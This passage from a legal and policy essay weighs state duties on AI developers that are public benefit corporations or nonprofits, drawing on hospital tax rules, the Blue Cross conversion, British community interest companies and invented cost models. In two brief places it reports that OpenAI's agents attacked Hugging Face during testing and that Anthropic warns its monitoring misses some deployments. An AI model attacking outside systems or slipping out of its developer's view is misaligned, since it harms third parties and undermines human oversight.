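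Some former OpenAI employees later took a position much closer to the form-based one. Goldman (2025) reported that in April 2025 nine of them were among more than 30 experts who urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI from escaping its nonprofit's control. Former employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, also submitted a brief in Musk's lawsuit. They urged the court to take the constraints of the original nonprofit form seriously, according to The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*.

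The best evidence against them is that the two attorneys general did enforce the promise, at least in part, by negotiating the 2025 agreements. The weakness is that enforcement depended entirely on their two offices. Roberto Tallarita, whom Fried and Reiter cite, thinks state attorneys general are too busy and understaffed to police nonprofits adequately. Fried and Reiter add that in OpenAI's case the attorneys general may also lack the will or the political clout.

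For PBCs the enforcement gap is much wider, and *Drakes Landing* made it more visible. Simmerman and colleagues report that a decision now counts as one no person of sound judgment would approve only if it amounts to corporate waste, roughly a deal so one-sided that the company gets next to nothing for what it gives up. Launching a profitable but dangerous model is almost never waste. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* also lost because they complained only about the stockholders' financial interests and did not challenge the balance as a whole.

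Anthropic's trust does not fill the gap. Stockholders can enforce its terms, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that they would presumably not sue lax trustees who allowed unsafe but profitable strategies, though they might sue trustees who harmed the company.

However, "unenforced" may be the wrong word for a duty that Delaware's legislators deliberately made weak. As Gadinis (2026) writes in a set of teaching slides, corporate form "confers discretion without directing its exercise". A PBC's directors promised to use their discretion, and mostly they do. If a state required Anthropic to put humanity first, it would be creating a new obligation, because the company never promised that in its charter. A legislature may still do this, but it needs a better reason than holding Anthropic to its word.

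### Whether the state may set the terms

Lawyers have argued for more than a century about what a corporation is, and the answer affects how much a state may require of it. Under the *concession theory*, a corporation exists because the state allows it to. The state gives the founders a legal person that can own property and outlive them, and it shields stockholders from the company's debts. In exchange, the state may attach conditions. The US Supreme Court expressed this idea in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906), calling the corporation "a creature of the State".

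In a 1979 law journal article, Robert Hessen of Stanford's Hoover Institution rejected the idea that incorporation is a favour from the state. He noted that incorporation in the United States had become customarily automatic by the mid-1840s. According to *Corporations*, a summary of his article, he concluded that this left the state with no independent role in the process. It is odd to call incorporation a favour if a clerk has to register anyone who files the right papers.

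Hessen preferred a contractual theory, in which people create a corporation by agreeing with each other. Many economists and lawyers hold the related view that a company is a "nexus of contracts" among investors, managers, workers and suppliers. Langlois (2016) explains that, on this view, the corporate entity is only a name for a bundle of contracts. Hill (2024), in *Hidden Fallacies in the Agency Theory of the Corporation*, criticises this model but acknowledges that it has dominated for more than four decades.

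If the contractual theory is right, the sentence about "safe AI for the benefit of all" in Tamarack's charter is a term its founders and investors agreed on. Outsiders, such as a chemist in Ohio or the state of California, are not parties to it, so they have no more right to enforce it than to enforce Tamarack's lease.

In a review of a book by the contractual theorist Larry Ribstein, Hayden and Bodie reply, "A corporation is not a contract. It is a state-created entity." They think scholars use the contractual theory to dismiss the idea that corporations owe the state anything. Padfield also defends the concession theory in *The Dodd-Frank Corporation*, drawing on the financial reforms that Congress passed after the 2008 crash.

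Limited liability is probably the hardest fact for the contractual side to explain. Suppose someone uses Tamarack's research assistant to make a poison, and the victims win more in damages than Tamarack owns. The law normally stops them from collecting the rest from Tamarack's stockholders, even though the victims never agreed to this limit. An agreement between Tamarack and its investors could not bind the victims in this way. Only a state can, and it seems fair for a state that gives investors this protection to ask for something in return.

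But Google's stockholders have the same protection. The concession theory therefore supports conditions on every corporation, and a legislator who wants to single out PBCs has to identify a benefit that the state gives only to them. The main candidate is the statutory protection for directors who balance interests, which has some value, but much less than a tax exemption. Anthropic and OpenAI also got that directors' protection from Delaware, so the theory does little to establish what California may demand of them. The constitutional limits on California's demands are a separate matter.

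Even a strict contractual theorist could accept a duty on companies to be truthful about the promises they advertise. Contracts depend on people not deceiving one another, so a state that punishes fraud may also impose this duty.

### A risky release to stay ahead of a rival

The commission in 25-0033 would have found extreme cases easy to judge, such as a PBC whose charter promises safe AI but that has no safety staff. It would have had more difficulty when a company had a serious argument that something dangerous was good for humanity.

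Suppose Tamarack has a new model that can plan the synthesis of chemicals, and its testers want four more months to improve the safeguards. Basalt, a rival that is an ordinary corporation and takes less care, is close to finishing a similar model. Tamarack's board decides to release now. It argues that the leader will attract the customers and the best researchers and set the standard others follow, so humanity is better off if Tamarack leads.

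Anthropic reasoned this way in February 2026, when it changed its pause commitments because of what competitors might release. But its founders also describe an opposite decision in their prospectus letter, which Gadinis quotes. They say the company held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Anthropic could defend both decisions under the same charter.

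To decide whether Tamarack's release serves its mission, a regulator would have to compare the risk that Tamarack's own model causes a disaster with the risk that Basalt takes the lead and causes one. In the invented figures below, Basalt taking the lead would add a 5% chance of disaster. The total risk is the sum of the two, which is close enough for numbers this small.

| | Release now | Wait four months |
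|---|---|---|
| Risk from Tamarack's own model | 2% | 0.5% |
| Chance that Basalt leads, according to Tamarack | 20% | 60% |
| **Total risk, according to Tamarack** | **3%** | **3.5%** |
| Chance that Basalt leads, according to the regulator's adviser | 40% | 60% |
| **Total risk, according to the adviser** | **4%** | **3.5%** |

Tamarack and the adviser agree about the model, Basalt's carelessness and what happens if Tamarack waits. They disagree only about how much an early release would reduce Basalt's chance of leading, but this leads them to opposite conclusions about whether to release now. With these numbers, releasing now is safer if it cuts that chance by more than 30 percentage points. I know of no method that would let a public body estimate the reduction with any confidence, so the regulator would probably end up choosing between two experts' hunches.

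The release might also prompt Basalt to hurry, a harm the table leaves out. Fried and Reiter note that as other developers catch up with OpenAI, the public gains less from OpenAI slowing down. Likewise, if three other companies are close behind Tamarack, whether it releases or waits will have little effect on who leads. The regulator would also have to put a value on the drugs that chemists might discover four months sooner.

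A regulator whose powers depend on legal form also has no authority over Basalt, so it could not inspect Basalt's safeguards to check the 5% figure or tell Basalt to wait. If it covered both companies, it could require both to fix their safeguards before release, and Tamarack's argument would be much weaker. Foreign rivals would remain, though, and Kreps, the Cornell professor, told Ortutay that competition from Chinese open-source models might lead Anthropic and OpenAI to rethink some of their guardrails.

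Regulators do make difficult judgments about benefit and risk. The US Food and Drug Administration decides whether a drug's benefits outweigh its dangers. But it has trial results for that drug, and it doesn't approve a risky drug on the ground that a careless manufacturer might otherwise win the market. An AI regulator with technical staff could probably answer a similarly narrow question, such as whether a model's safeguards against chemical misuse are good enough, but that question would be just as important for Basalt's model.

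A public body could also judge how Tamarack's board reached its decision. It could check whether the directors read the testers' report, asked anyone without a financial stake about Basalt's progress, and wrote down what would have changed their minds. None of these checks requires it to decide what is best for humanity. A determined board could follow these steps without taking them seriously, but it would at least leave a record.

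Fried and Reiter point out that benefiting society, unlike making a profit, is an open-ended goal, so a company can't design incentives that reward people for achieving it. This problem would affect commissioners as much as directors, because voters and governors would find it just as hard to tell whether a commission had done its job well.

### Decisions that rules about products miss

A law on companion chatbots applies when a company offers one to users, but much of what could go wrong at a frontier developer happens earlier. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Gadinis, Anthropic warns investors that its monitoring doesn't cover all of its deployments, and that it may lose visibility over its own processes as Claude writes most of its code. A company can also use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never release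 it.

Duties on the organisation can cover these decisions. This is the most convincing of the five premises, but it doesn't concern legal form. For example, California's 2024 bill SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's legal form. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its analysis of the bill with the "Right to Warn" letter, including the line about bespoke governance, and presented the bill as a way to strengthen companies' weak obligations.

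Before training such a model, a developer would have needed protections against theft and misuse, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety protocol. It would have had to assess the model before using it or offering it to others, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. In some circumstances, courts could have disregarded a corporate structure set up to avoid liability. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but a legislature could still write such duties for every large developer. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe their governance structures in their safety frameworks, as the Legislative Analyst's Office notes, whatever their legal form.

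Transfers of assets and changes of control are different, at least for nonprofits. If a charity sells its laboratory too cheaply or gives up control of a subsidiary, it may lose the means to carry out its charitable purpose, a risk an ordinary corporation doesn't face because it has no such purpose.

PBCs fall somewhere in between. A financing like the one in *Drakes Landing* could change who sets safety policy at a frontier developer, and no public body would have to approve it. But a change of owner at an ordinary corporation raises the same concern, as when SpaceX took over xAI. The concern specific to a PBC is that the new owners might have enough votes to delete its promise.

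### Which duties follow

The argument comes out quite differently for the two forms.

| Premise | Nonprofits | PBCs |
|---|---|---|
| The company gains from a public promise | Yes, including public money | Yes, mainly trust and freedom from stockholders |
| The promise goes unenforced | Partly; much depends on the attorney general | Mostly, though the promise itself is weak |
| The state may set terms | Yes, with a strong claim | Yes, but hardly more than for any corporation |
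| A public body can judge the benefit | On assets, purpose and control | On honesty and procedure |
| Duties on the organisation reach more decisions | Yes, and form matters for assets and control | Yes, but form matters little |

For nonprofits, the argument supports requiring state approval of some decisions, as well as disclosure and procedural duties. Officials already judge whether a charity gets a fair price in a transaction and whether the transaction serves the charity's purpose. A legislature could reasonably extend this review to a charity's control of a frontier developer. For example, it could require the attorney general's approval, rather than just notice, before the OpenAI Foundation gives up its power over OpenAI Group, since that power is arguably the most important thing the charity has.

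For PBCs, the argument supports disclosure duties and some procedural ones. A PBC makes its promise to a much wider audience than its stockholders, so a state could require it to publish its report on the public benefit, to explain the decisions in which profit and the public benefit conflicted most, and to announce in advance any plan to remove the benefit from its charter.

*Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026) calls for a second prospectus covering the risks to people other than investors. Such a document would be just as useful from SpaceX, so the proposal better suits a duty that applies regardless of legal form. A PBC's special duty could be limited to explaining how its directors weighed the public benefit, since that is what its promise adds.

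The argument does not support giving a commission power to approve a PBC's models according to whether they benefit humanity. If a model needs a regulator's permission because it is dangerous, Basalt should need permission for an equally dangerous model.

In the early-release case, a procedural duty would require Tamarack's directors to record, before the launch, the testers' objections and the directors' own forecast of Basalt's progress, with the evidence for that forecast. Tamarack would publish the record later, without any details that could help someone make a weapon. The regulator would not have to decide who was right about Basalt. A year later, anyone could compare the forecast with what Basalt had done. If the forecast had been badly wrong, Tamarack would find it harder to use the same argument again.

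## Evidence from nonprofit hospitals and British community interest companies

A duty to publish a report or ask for approval is only worth having if it changes how companies behave. No legislature has yet imposed a general duty on AI developers based on their legal form, so the evidence must come from other fields. For decades, nonprofit hospitals in the United States have had to benefit their communities in return for tax exemption, while for-profit hospitals have not. Britain has had community interest companies, a type of company meant to benefit the community, since 2005, and they have their own regulator.

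### What hospitals owe for their tax exemption

Nearly half of American hospitals are private nonprofits. To stay exempt from tax, they once had to provide charity care, which is free or discounted treatment for patients who can't afford it. The Congressional Research Service's *Nonprofit Hospitals, Tax Benefits, and Charity Care* (2026) recounts how the IRS dropped that requirement in 1969, after Medicare and Medicaid had brought public insurance to many older and poorer patients. Under the *community benefit standard* that replaced it, a hospital has to promote the health of a broad class of people in its community. Charity care, research, training and treating Medicaid patients at a loss all count, but the standard sets no minimum for any of them.

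The IRS listed six factors it would consider, such as whether a hospital takes part in Medicare and Medicaid. *Vague and Outdated Guidance Creates Challenges for Tax-Exempt Hospital Oversight* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, points out that taxable hospitals now commonly take part in both programs too. A nonprofit hospital can therefore meet part of the standard by doing what many taxable hospitals also do.

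The Affordable Care Act of 2010 added four specific duties in section 501(r) of the tax code. A nonprofit hospital must assess its community's health needs every three years and have a written financial assistance policy. It must not charge patients who qualify for assistance more than it generally bills insured patients, and it must try to find out whether a patient qualifies before it uses aggressive debt collection. The law doesn't set a minimum level of assistance, so a hospital could apparently comply with a policy that offers very little.

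Nonprofit hospitals received tax benefits worth an estimated $37.4 billion in 2021, about $12.8 million per hospital, and provided an estimated $15.7 billion in charity care. Whether they return as much as they receive depends on which other community benefits are counted. The Congressional Research Service cites one estimate of $94 billion for all community benefits, and another study in which 80% of hospitals gave back less than their tax benefits were worth. The second study presumably counted far fewer benefits. The American Hospital Association (2020) objects to judging hospitals by charity care alone, because they also lose money on patients with public insurance.

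### Charity care at nonprofit and for-profit hospitals

A 2021 study in *Health Affairs* by Ge Bai of Johns Hopkins University and four colleagues compared charity care at 4,663 hospitals, using the cost reports that hospitals file with Medicare. According to the abstract, reproduced in PNHP's *Charity care in government, nonprofit, and for-profit hospitals*, government hospitals spent $4.10 of every $100 in expenses on charity care, for-profit hospitals $3.80 and nonprofit hospitals $2.30. But the pattern varied a lot by place, and no type gave the most in a majority of the areas that had all three.

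These totals may be unfair to nonprofits. For-profit hospitals are more common in southern states, where more people lack insurance, and some critics suspect for-profits of labelling ordinary unpaid bills as charity. The Congressional Research Service describes a study that adjusted for location, size and teaching status and found no significant difference overall, although small and large hospitals showed opposite patterns. *Evaluation of Unreimbursed Medicaid Costs Among Nonprofit and For-Profit US Hospitals* (Bai, Zare and Hyman, 2022) examined losses on Medicaid patients, the largest community benefit that nonprofits report. These losses were almost identical at the two types of hospital, according to Newswise's *Study suggests misalignment between tax subsidies for nonprofit hospitals*.

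| Spending per $100 of expenses | Nonprofit | For-profit |
|---|---|---|
| Charity care, all hospitals | $2.30 | $3.80 |
| Charity care, small hospitals | $3.10 | $1.80 |
| Charity care, large hospitals | $2.60 | $3.70 |
| Losses on Medicaid patients | $2.51 | $2.53 |

Derek Jenkins and Vivian Ho of Rice University found that nonprofit hospitals' profits rose from $43.0 million in 2012 to $58.6 million in 2019, while their charity care fell from $6.65 million to $6.36 million, according to TechTarget's *Nonprofit Hospitals Offer Less Charity Care Despite Rising Profits*. Fewer people may have needed charity care because the Affordable Care Act insured many poorer patients during this period. But for-profit hospitals increased their charity care over the same years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *As nonprofit hospitals’ cash reserves grew, charity care spending fell*.

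A large effect of the duty should have shown up somewhere in these comparisons, and it's hard to find one. The duty may still have some effect, because nonprofit hospitals might have given even less without it.

### How the IRS checks

Weak enforcement is probably part of the explanation. Congress requires the IRS to review every exempt hospital's community benefits at least once every three years. IRS staff work from tax returns and public sources without contacting the hospital, and in 2024 they spent an average of 3.8 hours on each review. The Treasury Inspector General found that referrals for a full examination fell 98% between 2022 and 2024, after the IRS cut its list of questions from 207 to 17. In 2024 the agency completed nine examinations that had started with such a review, and required no change in six of them.

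The IRS can revoke a nonprofit hospital's tax exemption but almost never does. At a House hearing covered in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit hospitals' community benefit spending faces lawmaker scrutiny*, Representative Suzan DelBene cited a finding that the agency had not revoked one for insufficient community benefit in ten years.

The IRS has had more success enforcing the requirement that hospitals have a financial assistance policy. When a review finds a problem only with that policy, the hospital gets a lighter check. Of the 75 such checks completed in 2024, 85% ended with the hospital agreeing to fix something. An official can easily see whether a written policy explains who qualifies, but has no clear basis for deciding how much community benefit is enough.

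This supports the case for procedural duties on PBCs, but having a procedure doesn't guarantee that an organization will follow it. The Treasury Inspector General cites a 2019 KFF Health News investigation, which reported that 45% of nonprofit hospitals routinely billed patients who were poor enough to qualify for help. Likewise, Tamarack could publish an excellent procedure for approving risky releases and skip it when a rival was about to launch.

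### What happened when states set a number

Texas has tried to solve this vagueness by setting a minimum level of spending. Under a 1993 law, a nonprofit hospital can keep its tax exemption by spending at least 5% of its net patient revenue on community benefits, including at least 4% on charity care. Hospitals with a federal designation for treating many low-income patients comply automatically.

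Texas hospitals as a group have not cut their charity care to the minimum, as those above it might be expected to do. The Texas Hospital Association's *2026 Charity Care Explainer* (2026) reports that in 2024 they provided $3.4 billion (162%) more than a 4% standard would require. That implies about $5.5 billion of care against a requirement of $2.1 billion. This is an industry figure, and it includes care under government programmes for the poor. A statewide total could also hide cutbacks at individual hospitals.

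The legislature also made the minimum easier to meet. *Do non-profit hospitals provide more charity care* (Kennedy, Burney and colleagues, 2010) describes a 1995 amendment that left the rate at 4% but let hospitals subtract bad debts from their revenue before applying it. A hospital with $100 million in revenue and $10 million in bad debts then had to provide only $3.6 million of charity care instead of $4 million.

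Illinois provides better evidence about drift because its minimum applied to nonprofit hospitals but not to for-profit or public ones, so researchers could compare how the two groups changed. The Maxwell School's summary, *Rothbart paper on hospital responses to regulatory changes published in JPART*, reports that the minimum did not increase charity care on average. Hospitals that had been giving little gave more, while those that had been giving a lot did not respond or, if anything, gave less.

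Suppose a state required every AI developer that is a PBC or nonprofit to use 5% of its computing power for safety research. If Tamarack was using 2%, it would have to do more. A developer already using 12% would have no new reason to continue, and its investors could point out that the state considered 5% enough. Either company could also relabel ordinary product testing as safety research. A review of hospital policy cited by the Treasury Inspector General warns of a similar problem, that hospitals would focus on whatever counted towards their tax exemption rather than on what their communities needed most.

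### How California recovered $3.2 billion from Blue Cross

States have done better at protecting charitable assets when a health-care nonprofit converts. The best-known case is Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer whose structure came to be much like OpenAI's. It moved most of its private coverage business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, then sold shares in WellPoint to the public for $517 million in 1993, keeping about 80%.

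California law already required a nonprofit that became a for-profit company to give its full value to charity over time. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that about 25 companies had converted and used the proceeds to set up foundations. But Blue Cross had not itself converted, because it remained the nonprofit parent of its subsidiary. The state approved the transaction without a formal distribution of charitable assets.

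In 1994 the state's Department of Corporations reversed its position, deciding that the deal had failed to protect those assets (Consumer Reports, 2013). Blue Cross offered $100 million, but Gary Mendoza, the commissioner who had to approve its conversion, refused because the offer was far below the value the company had built up as a charity, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. His department hired independent consultants to value the company and advise on how to run new foundations.

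Blue Cross eventually gave up all its assets, worth more than $3.2 billion, or 32 times its first offer. These went to two new health foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. The foundations received a mixture of cash and shares in the new for-profit company (Community Catalyst, *Conversion and Preservation of Charitable Assets*, 2004). The California Endowment alone still has more than $3 billion.

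Mendoza had two advantages that an AI regulator might lack. WellPoint's shares traded publicly, so he could argue from a market price, and Blue Cross could not finish converting without his approval. Even so, he protected the money, not the way the insurer treated its customers. WellPoint remained a for-profit insurer, and the foundations made grants.

Later statutes on hospital conversions go further. California's Corporations Code requires a nonprofit hospital to get the attorney general's written consent before selling to a for-profit company. The attorney general must hold a public meeting before deciding, and can attach conditions to the consent. The attorney general can consider whether the price is fair, how the charity will use the proceeds, and whether local people will still be able to get care. Many states also require the proceeds to stay in charitable use, usually for a purpose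 related to the original mission, according to Managed Care's *Health plan foundations*.

Gray (2003), in *In This Issue*, reports that Maryland and Kansas rejected Blue Cross conversions and that a plan in North Carolina withdrew its proposal. A similar statute covering the OpenAI Foundation could let the attorney general consider the effect on its safety committee as well as the price, and refuse consent if that effect was unsatisfactory.

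### British community interest companies

A community interest company (CIC) is a limited company that exists to benefit a community, for example by running a local bus service or a repair workshop. To register, it must pass the *community interest test*, which asks whether a reasonable person might consider that its activities benefit the community. The word "might" makes the test easy to pass. The community can be the whole population, and a company that sells an ordinary product can pass by devoting its profits to a good cause, according to the CIC Regulator's *Information Pack* (2026). The regulator may also consider possible harm, but Tamarack could probably pass by pointing to the drugs its customers hope to discover.

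The law bars CICs from political campaigning, partly so that the regulator never has to judge the merits of political aims. The commission in Initiative 25-0033 would have had to make such judgments, because it could not have approved a company's benefit plan without taking positions on job losses and the concentration of power, which are political questions.

The form's main protection is the *asset lock*, which keeps a CIC's property from ending up in private hands. A CIC can sell property at market value or, with some conditions, give it to a charity or another CIC, but it can't give it to its owners. According to *Community Interest Companies Guidance* (2025), dividends to private investors can't exceed 35% of profits. A CIC can't become an ordinary company and can only dissolve or become a charity, whereas a Delaware PBC can usually drop its public benefit promise by a majority vote.

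Suppose investors put £10 million into a CIC that now has £50 million in property, no debts and a yearly profit of £2 million. Together they can receive at most £700,000 a year. If the company closes, they get their £10 million back, plus any unpaid dividend, and the rest goes to another protected body.

An asset lock is a much stronger promise than a PBC makes, but a frontier developer would struggle to raise money under one. Anthropic's investors presumably hoped their shares would become more valuable, and an asset lock would remove most of the reason to expect that.

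Each CIC must also file a yearly public report on what it has done for the community, how it consulted the people affected and what it paid its directors. CICs filed 23,202 reports in 2024–25, a year that began with 32,624 registered CICs, and some that did not file were probably too new to owe one. Murray found a far lower reporting rate among American benefit corporations. One likely reason for the difference is that CICs file the report with their annual accounts, and British companies are fined if their accounts are late.

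The regulator does little beyond registering companies. There were 37,081 CICs in March 2025, according to CIC Regulator's *Regulator of Community Interest Companies Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025), and Anderson (2026), a government spokesperson in the House of Lords, put the number at over 42,000 the following February. In 2024–25 the office:

- received 36 complaints
- opened no formal investigations
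- took no company's property into protection
- spent £380,212, or about £10 per company, which was less than it collected in fees.

In *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, Preston (2026) describes the regulator as one person who has nine part-time colleagues and whose main job is running the national company registry. Earlier annual reports also recorded no investigations.

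Preston thinks the CIC regulator receives so few complaints more likely because the public has never heard of it than because nearly all CICs behave well. The Fundraising Regulator, a separate body that oversees charitable collections, received 73 complaints about CICs in the year to August 2025. It has since found that two CICs collected money without the correct licences and put undue pressure on people to donate, according to Civil Society's *Code breaches found at two CICs over licenses and fundraiser behaviour* (2026). The government nevertheless plans to merge the CIC regulator into the company registry.

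The asset lock may need little policing, because it is written into a company's articles, which a buyer's lawyers will read before a sale. The lack of investigations therefore doesn't show that the lock fails. The lack of supervision is more worrying for the requirement to keep benefiting the community, which is much vaguer.

### What carries over to AI

Hospitals can measure charity care in dollars, even though people disagree about how much is enough, but AI safety has no comparable unit. A developer could double its testing budget and still miss a serious flaw, so a spending minimum would probably work even less well for AI than it has for hospitals. A specific duty, such as having an outside team test a model before release, would suit AI better because an official could check whether the company had done it.

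The government can penalise a nonprofit hospital by revoking its tax exemption. PBCs have no exemption to lose, so a legislature would have to rely on fines or court orders. The IRS almost never revokes a hospital's exemption, which suggests that officials hesitate to impose very severe penalties. The top fine in 25-0033, a full year's revenue, might have gone unused for the same reason. Smaller fines that officials were willing to impose would probably change behaviour more.

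The British record is a poor guide to how an AI regulator would perform because the companies are so small. An office that spends £10 on each of 37,000 companies can't watch them closely, whereas the California commission would have had a much larger budget and perhaps two or three developers to oversee. Blue Cross is a better comparison because one department with hired experts concentrated on one large company. However, the department took about three years to get the money, and its question was much simpler than whether a model is safe.

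A hospital that gives too little charity care this year can give more next year, so a review every three years may be frequent enough to catch the shortfall. California approved the wrong deal for Blue Cross in 1993 but recovered the money by 1996. Failures by AI developers may not be reversible. No regulator can recover every copy of a dangerous model once a company has published it for anyone to download, and OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face during a test by the time the company realised they were its own. A yearly report would come too late in either case, so a state that wants to prevent such failures needs a check before the release or the test, much as California requires consent before the sale of a hospital.

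## Companies the rule would miss, and companies that could change form

A check before release protects people only if it applies to the developers that might release something dangerous. If a state required one only for public benefit corporations and nonprofits today, the rule would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceX. The rule could also stop applying to OpenAI or Anthropic if that company changed its legal form.

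### The same danger under a different charter

A model that can help someone make a nerve agent is just as dangerous if its developer's charter contains no public-benefit commitment. Legislators often regulate part of a problem first, and covering two of the largest developers may be better than covering none. But a partial rule can backfire, because customers can move to a developer it doesn't cover.

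Suppose Tamarack and Basalt, its careless rival with an ordinary charter, each have half the market. Each use of Tamarack's model does one unit of expected harm and each use of Basalt's does two, so the average is 1.5. A form-based duty then makes Tamarack's model 30% safer, but also delays its release and raises its price. If every customer stays, average harm falls to 1.35. If customers worth 12% of the market move to Basalt, it rises to just over 1.5, which cancels the rule's benefit. These numbers are invented, but the more careful Tamarack already was, the fewer customers need to switch to cancel the benefit.

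The rule would also regulate companies whose charters commit them to benefiting humanity more heavily than companies without that commitment, which could discourage founders from making it.

A defender can reply that the rule applies to companies because of what they promised, not because of the risk they pose. A carmaker that offers a ten-year warranty has to honour it even if its rivals offered only three years, and few people would think this unfair. On this view, Basalt is exempt because it made no such promise.

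I think this reply works, but only for some duties. The carmaker is bound by its warranty because it wrote the terms. If a state interprets "safe AI for the benefit of all" to require retraining displaced workers, it is holding Tamarack to a promise the company never made. The reply can therefore justify duties to report honestly and to protect charitable assets, but not a power to approve new models, which has to be justified by the danger those models pose.

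### How xAI left

Elon Musk's xAI has already quietly dropped its public benefit status. The Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023) dates the company's formation to 9 March 2023 and lists its type only as "Domestic Corporation", but it was a benefit corporation with a stated purpose of having a positive impact on society and the environment. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and to publish a report.

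xAI gave up the status in May 2024. CNBC reported the change the following year from records filed with Nevada's secretary of state, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, in an earlier case than the one that reached a jury. In May 2025, a year after the change, Fortune (2025) was still listing xAI among the AI companies that had incorporated as PBCs.

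After xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, it no longer had to provide the public with an assessment or a report. It kept developing Grok and is now part of SpaceX. If a state had attached safety duties to the benefit corporation form in 2023, xAI could have ended them with the same little-noticed filing.

xAI's decision to give up its public benefit status is weak evidence that regulation drives companies out of the form, because no AI law depended on that status and xAI's reasons are unclear. But keeping the status required little more than an assessment and a report, so it was probably not worth much to xAI. The company's year of silence about the change is an easier problem to fix, because a state could require companies to announce such a change before it takes effect.

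### When leaving pays

A simple model helps to show how much a duty can cost before a company leaves. Let *V* be the yearly value of the form to the people who control the company, *D* the yearly cost of the duties, and *L* the one-off cost of leaving. Multiplying *L* by a rate of return *r* turns it into a yearly cost. The company keeps the form while

*V* > *D* − *rL*

or, rearranged, while *D* is less than *V* + *rL*. That sum is the most a duty can cost before leaving pays.

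Tamarack can change its legal form by a stockholder vote. Assume its current form earns it trust from customers and recruits worth $8 million a year, that changing form would cost $20 million in legal fees and bad publicity, and that *r* is 10%.

Alder, an invented nonprofit, owns a laboratory worth $5 billion, the same as Tamarack. CalMatters reported that OpenAI found it hard to raise capital and pay staff in equity as a nonprofit, so we assume that Alder's form costs it a net $50 million a year, even after its tax exemption. But Alder can't simply vote to convert and keep all its assets. OpenAI's restructuring went ahead after it agreed to place roughly 25% of its assets in a nonprofit, according to CalMatters, while Blue Cross of California had to give up all its assets. The table shows both cases for Alder.

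| | Tamarack | Alder, if a quarter of its value stays with charity | Alder, if all of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly value of the form (*V*) | $8 million | −$50 million | −$50 million |
| One-off cost of leaving (*L*) | $20 million | $1.25 billion | $5 billion |
| Yearly equivalent (*rL*) | $2 million | $125 million | $500 million |
| **Most a duty can cost before leaving pays** | **$10 million** | **$75 million** | **$450 million** |

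Neither Tamarack nor Alder would change its legal form to avoid a yearly public report that costs $1 million. Tamarack would change form to avoid a duty to get approval before each release, if that duty cost $30 million a year in delayed sales. Alder would stay and pay, even though it dislikes its form and Tamarack likes its own. The duty therefore constrains Alder, the nonprofit, far more than Tamarack because changing form would cost Alder more, not because its models are more dangerous.

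The last column is an upper limit. Any assets Alder leaves with charity are a cost to its future owners but not to society, and a buyer who pays cash for the laboratory gets the laboratory in return. Alder's staff can also leave without its assets, as most of OpenAI's employees threatened to do in November 2023, and the law may then have little left to protect.

A levy alone might not make a very large PBC give up that status. Larkspur has $40 billion of revenue. If being a PBC increases its sales by 1%, at a 30% profit margin, the form is worth $120 million a year, which equals the highest assessment Larkspur would have paid under Initiative 25-0033. The commission's power to delay new models would have been a much stronger reason to change form. Anthropic would also lose more by changing than xAI did, because it has advertised its form to customers and stockholders, who would notice the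 change.

In the model, the people in control care only about money. But Anthropic's founders might keep its legal form on principle, and legislators would presumably least want to discourage founders who think this way.

### Why founders might choose neither form

Founders can also avoid the duties by never adopting the form. For example, either form might be worth $5 million a year to a new laboratory whose founder sees a one-in-five chance that the state will later add duties costing $30 million a year.

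As a PBC, the laboratory could leave the form if the duties came, which would cost it the equivalent of $2 million a year. Its expected gain from the form is 0.8 × $5 million − 0.2 × $2 million, or $3.6 million a year. As a nonprofit that couldn't afford to leave, it would bear the duties at a net loss of $25 million a year. Its expected result is 0.8 × $5 million − 0.2 × $25 million, a loss of $1 million a year. The founder would choose the PBC because its promise is easier to abandon.

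If the founder thought investors disliked the PBC form too, an ordinary corporation would look better than either, and the founder could still publish a mission statement about humanity. Sam Altman told reporters that raising money would "maybe be easier" if OpenAI were a "fully normal company", according to Fortune.

### Blocking conversions: California's AB 501

The most direct answer to avoidance is to forbid it. Assemblymember Diane Papan, a Democrat, tried this for nonprofits in March 2025, while OpenAI was still planning to restructure. Bloomberg Law's *California Bill Would Block OpenAI From For-Profit Conversion* (2025) noted that her bill, AB 501, did not mention OpenAI. It applied to any "startup venture capital nonprofit", which meant a charity that met at least three of six conditions within ten years. CalMatters' *AB 501* (2026) preserves the text:

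- revenue of at least $100 million over five years
- a stake in for-profit companies that had raised over $1 billion from outside or had another for-profit investor
- officers, directors or employees who held, or had been offered, a stake in such a company
- the departure of a majority of the board within 12 months
- more than $5 million a year in pay for its leaders
- total pay above 75% of its expenses

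The condition about departing directors seems to describe OpenAI in November 2023. Such a charity could not convert to a for-profit form or transfer more than $100 million of assets to a for-profit buyer. Papan tried to block some obvious ways round the ban by counting all transfers to one buyer within 60 months as a single transaction, including those made through intermediaries, and by defining "assets" to include know-how and rights of control.

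The AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun and the law professor Lawrence Lessig signed a petition for the bill, as did Marcus, who named them in *Bill that would have blocked OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit*. *New Bill AB 501 to Prevent OpenAI’s Non-profit Conversion*, an online appeal for more signatures, argued that nonprofits should answer for the commitments in their charters.

The ban was in the bill for ten days. On 3 April Papan replaced it, without announcement, with rules about liens on aircraft, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Bill to Block OpenAI’s For-Profit Move Gutted* (2025). No committee had voted on the original. She later rewrote the bill again to target people who file false liens to harass others. That version passed both houses with no votes against, and the governor signed it in September 2026.

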